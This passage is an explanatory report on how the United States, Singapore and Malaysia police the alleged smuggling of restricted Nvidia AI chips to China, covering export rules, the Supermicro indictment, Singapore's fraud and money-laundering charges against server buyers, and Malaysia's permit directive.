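# Enforcement against AI chip smuggling through Singapore and Malaysia

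## What does US law forbid, and how is it enforced outside the United States?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The restrictions are export controls, laws that require a government licence before certain goods leave a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses the licences. Restricted chips have still reached China, and prosecutors, journalists and researchers have traced some of the alleged routes through Southeast Asia, particularly Singapore and Malaysia. Both countries also legally buy large quantities of Nvidia hardware.

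Three governments police this trade, each under its own law. US prosecutors charge people with breaking American export rules. Singapore has charged server buyers with fraud. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has required a permit for exports of US-made AI chips since July 2025. Few of the cases have reached a verdict, so most of what is publicly known about the smuggling is still alleged or suspected.

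In export controls, the end user is the person or company that will ultimately use the goods. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. Transshipment means moving goods through a country on their way to somewhere else. It is routine in a port like Singapore's, but it can also hide diversion.

### The chip rule from 2022 to December 2026

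BIS controls chips mainly by performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and so do some weaker chips that pack their computing power into a small area. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

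The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first version of the rule on 7 October 2022. A year later it revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the limits and applied them to more countries. Under the revision, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, wherever the company is located. A Chinese firm can therefore no longer avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS restated this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

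US policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide in tiers, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it dropped the restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

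The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law on 15 January 2026. BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. For approval, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and the exporter must show that the exports will not delay American orders.

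The softer treatment covers only shipments from the United States for users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a trader in Singapore wants to send the same H200 to China, or if a buyer in Malaysia is Chinese-owned. Most other buyers in Singapore and Malaysia have also needed a licence since 19 November 2026, under an interim rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

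| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a user in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| H200 from Singapore or Malaysia to China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Blackwell chip to China from anywhere | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| H200 or Blackwell chip to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore or Malaysia | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
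| H200 or Blackwell chip to another buyer in Singapore or Malaysia | Licence needed since 19 November 2026, except for qualifying US-owned users |

### Why the rule applies to a chip already abroad

US law can also restrict re-exports, which are shipments of US-origin goods from one foreign country to another. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of any item "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". Jurisdiction applies regardless of who owns the item or where it is, so a server assembled in California is still covered after its second or third sale.

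Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, but US export controls can still apply to them through BIS's foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items when American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. The version for advanced chips applies to all destinations, and BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

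A Singaporean trader who ships a controlled server to Shenzhen without a licence commits an offence under US law, even if no American takes part in the deal, but may not have broken Singaporean law. US law determines what US courts may punish and whom US suppliers may serve, but it does not oblige foreign customs officers to inspect shipments. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get round them (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

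BIS has some leverage short of arrests. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which nobody may send the company US-controlled goods without a licence. It can also hold up shipments or ask for an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter declared them to be. Checks abroad depend on the host government. Singapore facilitated one in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data-centre company under investigation.

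Enforcement would be simpler if the United States, Singapore and Malaysia agreed on a common list of controlled goods and each enforced it under its own law. The nearest thing is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body of 42 states, founded in 1996, that maintains lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. No treaty binds the members, and they change the lists only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. The lists have long had an entry for high-performance computers, which can cover some AI servers, but the United States created its entry for AI chips outside Wassenaar. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is a member, though Singapore models its own control list on Wassenaar's. A country whose list omits a chip can use a catch-all control, a rule that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden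 use, but this requires evidence of what the exporter knew.

### The alleged route, and the sales that only look like it

The route through Singapore and Malaysia, as the public allegations describe it, runs as follows:

1. A company in Singapore orders servers containing Nvidia chips from a US server maker and gives the maker an end user that the rules allow.
2. The maker ships the servers to Singapore on the strength of that declaration.
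3. The Singapore company, or someone acting with it, sends them on to Malaysia.
4. The final destination disappears from the paperwork. Investigators suspect China.

In February 2025 Singapore police arrested three men over sales of servers that later went to Malaysia. Singapore charged the men with defrauding the suppliers, which prosecutors can prove without showing where the servers ended up. The arrests therefore do not prove that Chinese companies are building a hidden network of computing power abroad, although Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, treats the case as proof.

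Trade statistics give some support for the last step. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, includes a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That caution is appropriate, because such gaps also arise innocently when the importing country records where goods were made and the exporting country records where they are going next, as often happens. Still, a sixfold gap in this particular product is hard to dismiss.

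Records of individual shipments show far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. A careful smuggler would leave them out, so the figure is a minimum and a poor guide to the size of the trade.

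Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore is based on where customers are billed, not where the chips go, though people often cite it as evidence of smuggling. In the quarter to July 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to an Nvidia filing quoted by Wccftech, a hardware news site. That is about $10.3 billion of the $46.7 billion total given in Nvidia (2026). Nvidia explained in the filing Wccftech quotes that customers use Singapore for centralised invoicing. A multinational can pay through its Singapore office for servers shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Texas. Some of the revenue also comes from gaming hardware, since several makers of graphics cards have operations in Singapore.

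According to Tham, only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are used in Singapore, and most of those invoiced there never enter the country. The gap between 22% and 1% therefore mostly reflects invoicing. Smuggled servers could account for some of it, but its size does not indicate how many there are.

The billing figure is also going out of date. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, Nvidia breaks down revenue by where customers are headquartered and warns that the shipping location may differ. A Singapore share calculated this way cannot be compared with the old 22%, and neither method counts the chips physically in Singapore.

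### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At those volumes, smuggled chips would have made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a median of 10%.

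Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is later and more detailed, and also covers 2025. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a single Blackwell chip counts as more than two. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. The estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS figure.

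Epoch AI's final estimate blends two others, one based on diversion and one on resale. For the first, it added up the chips in every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, with a median assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

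The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI lacked data on chips, so it chose the rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed it to range from 10% to 80%. Two cases, the Supermicro indictment and the chips allegedly missing at Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged smuggling behind the estimate, and no court has ruled on either. The rough agreement with CNAS is weak confirmation because Epoch AI built the resale half of its model on the CNAS method.

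Still, this is the best public estimate, and even its low end amounts to hundreds of thousands of chips. It covers every route into China, so it can't be used to work out the share that passes through Singapore or Malaysia. It also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

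The Disruptive Technology Strike Force has handled part of the US criminal enforcement. The Justice and Commerce departments launched it on 16 February 2023, together with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, to keep advanced technology from foreign adversaries, according to the Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024). The Justice Department's National Security Division and BIS lead it jointly. At launch it also included 14 US Attorneys' Offices, the federal prosecutors for particular districts, across 12 metropolitan regions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

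The Disruptive Technology Strike Force relies on the powers of its member agencies. FBI and Homeland Security agents investigate, US Attorneys bring charges in federal courts, and BIS controls licences and the Entity List. The Justice Department announced the strike force's first five cases and four arrests in May 2023. The cases ranged from export violations to theft of trade secrets, so these totals don't measure action against chip smuggling in particular.

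The Strike Force is a US body and has no authority in Singapore or Malaysia. Its agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a suspect in Singapore. They have to ask the local police, who follow local law and may not act. Its closest equivalent to a formal foreign partnership is a network that the two departments set up with Japan and South Korea in 2024, which does not include Singapore or Malaysia. The Strike Force's current status is unclear. The Justice Department has archived the fact sheet on its first year with a warning that the information may be outdated. In March 2026, the department credited the FBI, BIS and its own counterintelligence and export control section with investigating its largest chip case, but did not mention the Strike Force.

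### The indictment of Liaw, Chang and Sun

That case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, sat on the board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in sales in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China in violation of export law, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

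Prosecutors allege that the men sold the servers to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, identified in the indictment only as Company-1. Company-1 was the nominal customer, but according to the passage that Epoch AI quotes, it had no capacity to store or use so many machines, and most of what it ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China through a network of brokers. The defendants allegedly covered the sales with false documents and displayed dummy servers in place of the real ones to satisfy inspectors and auditors. If that is true, it is a problem for end-use checks in general, since inspectors learn little about what is inside the servers by counting them.

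Reports of the case cite two figures. The servers that went to Company-1 were worth about $2.5 billion, and prosecutors explicitly state that servers worth about $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors evidently believe the true amount is higher, and Epoch AI assumes in its estimate that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

The Justice Department has not said publicly which Southeast Asian country Company-1 operated in, so the case shows how diversion through the region allegedly works but is not evidence against any company in Singapore or Malaysia. Epoch AI concludes from the reporting on suppliers that Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different firms.

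Liaw and Sun have pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges* reported that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond and that the judge had set the trial for 2 November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw's lawyer disclosed in June that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, and that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted on the day of the arrests in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, is not in US custody, and the Justice Department described him as a fugitive. US agents could arrest Liaw and Sun, who were in the United States, but they depend on foreign police to arrest Chang.

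Only a minimum count of US chip-smuggling prosecutions is possible, because the Justice Department announces them one at a time. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions through 2025 includes four that went to US courts: the cases of Supermicro, Hao Global in Texas, Janford Realtor in Florida and ALX Solutions in California. The charges name twelve people: three each in the Supermicro and Hao Global cases, four in the Janford Realtor case and two in the ALX Solutions case. The Hao Global case has already produced a plea deal, which covers 1,776 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes reached China. That is little more than 1% of the amount Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case, in which nobody has yet stood trial.

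## How has Singapore prosecuted server buyers without enforcing US export controls?

By November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies over purchases of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. None of the charges is for breaking an export control. Prosecutors mainly allege that buyers lied to server makers about who would use the machines, and that other people and companies took a share of the proceeds.

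The approach fits the position Tan See Leng, then Second Minister for Trade and Industry, explained to parliament on 18 February 2025, nine days before the first charges. Singapore's export law follows the lists of multilateral bodies and the sanctions of the UN Security Council. Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce controls that other countries impose on their own. Tan gave the US chip rules as an example, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025).

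The government expects companies in Singapore to take foreign export controls into account where they apply. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued with the trade ministry that April, warned of action against companies that use "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that apply to them. It also encouraged companies to check their customers and end users, but it did not ban the sale of any chip.

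### What Singapore's own export law covers

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since January 2003, requires permits for exports of listed military and dual-use goods. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025. According to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), it follows the 2024 versions of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list and the European Union's dual-use list. The EU list combines the items controlled by four multilateral bodies, including Wassenaar.

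A unilateral US control on a chip therefore does not add that chip to Singapore's list. To rely on the older entry for high-performance computers, prosecutors would have to show that the particular machines met its technical limits. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister would say of the servers' contents only that they might include Nvidia chips.

The Act also has a narrow catch-all control. According to Feroz (2025), in *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*, it applies when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods are meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can carry them, or when Customs has notified the exporter of this. The control therefore does not cover servers that a Chinese company wants for training a commercial chatbot.

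When Singaporean and US law both prohibit the same conduct, Singapore can extradite a suspect to the United States. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* describes a Singaporean man who tried to buy arms and ammunition for a foreign terrorist organisation, which was an offence under Singapore's Act. A Singapore court ordered his extradition at the request of the United States, where he was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

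### What prosecutors must prove

The main charge is fraud under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. The wording, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*, does not mention exports. In a case about server purchases, prosecutors must prove four things:

- The accused made a statement to the supplier, for instance that the buyer would be the end user.
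- The statement was untrue or misleading.
- The accused knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading.
- The accused acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers reached China, that the chips inside were controlled, or that anyone broke US law. They do not even have to prove that the lie mattered to the sale. The statute is broader than the description that the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, gave reporters, which was that fraud is a false statement that induces someone to act as they otherwise would not have.

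Promises are harder to prosecute than statements of fact, because a buyer who promises to keep the servers and sells them a year later may have meant the promise at the time. According to the definition that LawPlayer reproduces, a representation can concern the speaker's own state of mind, so a promise the buyer never intended to keep can count as false. Prosecutors then need evidence of what the buyer intended when placing the order, such as messages or a resale already agreed.

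### The raids and the first charges

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Shanmugam said at a press conference on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country and that the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The timing still led to speculation, because in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable AI model, and US lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. The tip may well have started the case, but pressure from Washington may also have given the police a reason to move quickly.

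On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies for suspected fraud, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Customs was separately investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, which deal with trade in general. The police did not mention the Strategic Goods (Control) Act in that announcement, and none of the charges announced since falls under any of the three laws.

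Prosecutors charged three of the nine the next day. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, both Singaporeans, worked for Aperia, a group of technology companies of which Wei was chief executive. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who, according to police, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. His case is separate from the alleged Aperia conspiracy.

The original charges did not name the suppliers. According to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case*, the charges alleged that Wei and Woon promised a supplier in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient or end users, and that Li told a supplier in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

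On 6 March prosecutors identified the suppliers as Dell and Supermicro (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). They named Dell in the existing charge against Wei and Woon and added a second charge over similar statements to Supermicro. Li's alleged false statement was also made to Supermicro. Prosecutors brought a further charge against Li under the Computer Misuse Act, over access to a bank account used to make and receive payments for Luxuriate Your Life.

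A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. This is the value of the deals under suspicion, not of chips shown to have reached China. Prosecutors have since added purchases from a third supplier, so the total may now be higher.

Shanmugam said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether the servers stayed in Malaysia, and Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. He also said customs documents might have misstated the servers' final destination, in which case the buyers would have defrauded Singapore's own agencies. That possibility has not so far led to charges, and the fraud charges announced since then all concern statements to suppliers.

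### The new charges of 2026

In May 2025 prosecutors called the case complex and asked for a 12-week adjournment, and the judge granted eight weeks, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. By then, Li was free on S$1 million bail.

On 2 April 2026, more than a year after the first three defendants were charged, prosecutors charged a fourth, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes the alleged lie as a factual claim that Aperia International would be the end user. It also identifies Dell's Singapore branch as the recipient of that claim, which helps to place the offence in Singapore.

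In July prosecutors widened the case. They now allege that Wei, Woon and Lim deceived three suppliers (Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Asus) between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user. They also charged companies for the first time, namely three in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the fullest official account.

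In the July charges, prosecutors also allege that Wei used about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$42 million) and received another S$3.2 million in personal bank accounts. Woon and Lim each allegedly received about S$1 million. Even before a verdict, police have blocked any sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The allegations against Li changed too. Prosecutors now say Li made false statements to Supermicro twice in November 2023, claiming to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and saying the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Li is also charged with running the company's business for a fraudulent purpose and with helping another company's director neglect his duties.

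### The charges over 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

These are money-laundering charges. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes Shi's 41 counts as consenting to money laundering by the two companies, and EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) confirms this, though AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) at one point describes them as consenting to fraud. Nobody has accused Shi of lying to Dell, Supermicro or Asus. EconoTimes explains that if Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, they were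 the benefits of a crime, and the companies that bought them allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe they were.

The new charges bring the total to five individuals and six companies. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published a day earlier, gives a total of four individuals and four companies up to July 2026.

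| Defendant | Charges by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 each of fraudulent trading, computer misuse and abetting a director's neglect of duty |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of consenting to money laundering |
| Aperia International | 5 of fraud |
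| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech (Aperia group) | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering |

Each fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual, and each money-laundering count up to 10 years and a fine of S$500,000. A company convicted of money laundering could be fined S$1 million per count or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater.

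The Shi case depends on the Aperia case, because prosecutors will struggle to present Aperia International's servers as the benefits of fraud if a court acquits the company. The alleged sales could also help the fraud case. If Aperia told suppliers it was the end user and then sold 917 servers to outside buyers, the sales would suggest that its claim was false. The invoices for sales between Singapore companies should be in Singapore, so prosecutors could use them without knowing where the servers went next.

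### The defence

Wei's lawyers said on 6 July 2026 that Wei and the three Aperia companies would contest all the charges (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reported a not guilty plea the next day. Hess also describes the case as being about rerouting servers to China, which goes further than the charges police have published.

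US chip rules changed repeatedly while Aperia was buying servers, as the lawyers argue. This could help Wei on the question of dishonesty if the executives were confused about what suppliers needed to know. It helps less on whether the statements were true, because whether Aperia was going to be the end user did not depend on US rules.

The court scheduled pre-trial conferences on 14 August 2026 for Wei and the Aperia companies. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Published reports give no trial date for any defendant. Twenty-one months after the first arrests, no court has ruled whether a false end-user statement about AI servers amounts to fraud under section 424B.

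### How far fraud law can reach

The main advantage of prosecuting buyers for lying to suppliers is that Singapore does not need to agree with anyone on which chips to control. If the United States restricts another chip, Singapore can prosecute a buyer who lies to get it without changing its own law. The possible sentences are long, and the money-laundering charges also put later buyers at risk of prosecution, even if they never spoke to the supplier.

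But fraud charges work only if the buyer lied to a supplier who asked about the buyer's plans for the servers. Suppliers ask largely because US rules make them responsible for knowing their customers, so Singapore is in effect punishing false answers to questions prompted by US rules. A trader who buys servers from a reseller that asks no questions, and ships them to China with accurate customs documents, may break US law without committing fraud in Singapore. The same may be true of a buyer who intended to keep the servers but later changed plans.

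Fraud charges also come late, whereas an export permit requirement gives officials a reason to stop a shipment at the port. Singapore's case began with a tip about servers being exported to Malaysia, and the alleged false statements date back to November 2023, fifteen months before the raids.

The other weakness is that prosecutors need order forms, emails and end-user declarations held by the supplier, which is the victim of the alleged fraud. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing. Dell has a branch in Singapore, but where the records are in the United States, Singapore's police have to ask for them. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Supermicro gave only limited cooperation in the related Megaspeed inquiry.

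Evidence of where the servers went can be the best proof that an end-user statement was false. Shanmugam said that Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders", and that Malaysia would have any records of where the servers went next.

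## What does Malaysia's permit rule cover, and how well is it enforced?

Malaysia did not yet control exports of AI chips, so it had little to tell Singapore about where the servers went. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) still said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", as Fortune (2025) reported. MITI also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods that those governments controlled.

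On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a permit to export advanced AI chips. Customs officers have since seized servers at least twice. However, the rule has a narrower legal basis than MITI's announcement suggested, and it applies only to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia.

### Which chips the directive covers

The permit rule is in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The Controller, a MITI official, issued it under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. The directive took effect immediately, and MITI updated it in December 2025.

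The directive defines chips using the same measure as the US rule, total processing performance (TPP), and the same main threshold of 4,800. Below that threshold, it also takes into account a chip's performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area of its processing circuitry in square millimetres.

| TPP | Performance density needed for the directive to apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
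| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

The two lower bands apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are far above the top threshold. The H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, falls just outside the directive. The directive also covers computers that contain a covered chip, and most of the alleged smuggling involves complete servers.

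MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), describes the rule as applying to American chips. The directive's technical definitions aren't limited to American chips, so a Chinese chip with the same performance would also meet them.

### How the permit works

The duty to notify falls on anyone who intends to export covered chips, tranship them or bring them into Malaysia in transit. MITI addressed the directive to intermediary companies and freight forwarders as well as exporters. The procedure has four steps:

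1. The company checks whether the chips or servers meet the technical definitions.
2. If it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use them for a "restricted activity", it notifies the Strategic Trade Secretariat, an office within MITI, at least 30 days before the shipment.
3. The authorities decide whether the shipment may go ahead.
4. The company applies for a strategic trade permit. It must attach the manufacturer's export control classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

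The re-export licence requirement ties Malaysia's decision to American law. A trader who wants to send H200 servers from Johor to Shenzhen needs a licence from BIS, which reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. Without that licence, the application to MITI is incomplete. Malaysia can therefore support the US restriction on China without banning these exports in its own law. The directive does not specify what an exporter should attach when the country of origin requires no licence for the shipment.

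The directive warns that anyone who falsely declares the chips or evades the permit requirement may face enforcement under the Strategic Trade Act and other Malaysian laws. The directive itself sets no fine or prison term.

### All exports, or only suspicious ones?

MITI announced that "all exports, tranships and transits" of the chips would need a permit. It based the requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all control for goods that are not on Malaysia's Strategic Items List. Section 12 applies only if the exporter knows of or suspects a restricted use.

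The directive does not resolve the difference. One paragraph repeats the condition from section 12. A later one requires any person who intends to export "such Advanced AI Chips" to obtain a permit. That phrase could mean every chip that meets the technical definitions, or only those whose exporter suspects a restricted use. On the second reading, a trader with no grounds for suspicion would not have to notify anyone or obtain a permit.

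Customs officers have followed the broad reading. For both seizures they announced in 2026, they told reporters that re-exporting the servers required a permit, without mentioning evidence of what the exporter knew about the final use. Airport inspectors can apply this reading in practice, but a defendant could argue that a directive cannot create a duty wider than the section of the Act it is based on.

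### A weapons law applied to commercial chips

A bigger problem is the definition of a restricted activity, which covers activities that support weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and transactions with people engaged in such activities. The law firms Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, and Rahmat Lim, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), both describe the directive in those terms. Baker McKenzie adds that the directive responds to concern about traders using Malaysia to get around US export controls.

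Those are different aims. Much of China's demand for Nvidia chips comes from companies that train and run commercial AI models. A trader who knows that servers are going to a Chinese chatbot company may know that the sale breaks US law without knowing of any link to a weapon. Singapore's catch-all control has the same limit.

The part of the definition about transactions is broader. If the Chinese buyer also works on missiles, for example, a sale might count as a transaction with someone engaged in a restricted activity, even if the chips are for something else. Prosecutors would still have to show that the exporter knew about the restricted activity or had reason to suspect it, which will be difficult when brokers conceal the final buyer.

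False declarations are easier to prove. If an exporter describes a server with AI chips as "computer components", officers can check the claim by opening the box. Malaysian prosecutors could therefore bring cases like Singapore's, except that the lie would be to customs rather than to the supplier.

Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would remove both legal difficulties, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter knows about their use. In July 2025 MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add them. A year later it had apparently not done so. In its notification to the World Trade Organization of 17 July 2026, recorded in the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), Malaysia still classed advanced AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

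### Imports and rented computing

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, nor does it require data centres to disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). MITI therefore has no list of imported chips to compare with those still in the country. If a company imports 1,000 servers and later sends 400 of them to China under a false description, the permit system will not detect the loss unless an inspector opens the shipment.

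Data centres can also serve Chinese customers without exporting anything. Teoh reports that industry sources estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. These are Nvidia's conditions rather than Malaysian law, and they apply only to its partners.

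The permit rule does not cover renting out servers remotely. The directive lists only hardware and applies only when that hardware leaves Malaysia or passes through it. A customer in Beijing who rents a server in Johor sends it data and instructions over the internet and receives the results the same way. The chips stay in Malaysia, so the rental needs no export permit.

Half of Malaysia's capacity could run about 500,000 H100s, since each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment. That is not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The true number must be lower, because data centres also run ordinary websites, storage and business software. Still, a Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them out.

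### The police inquiry

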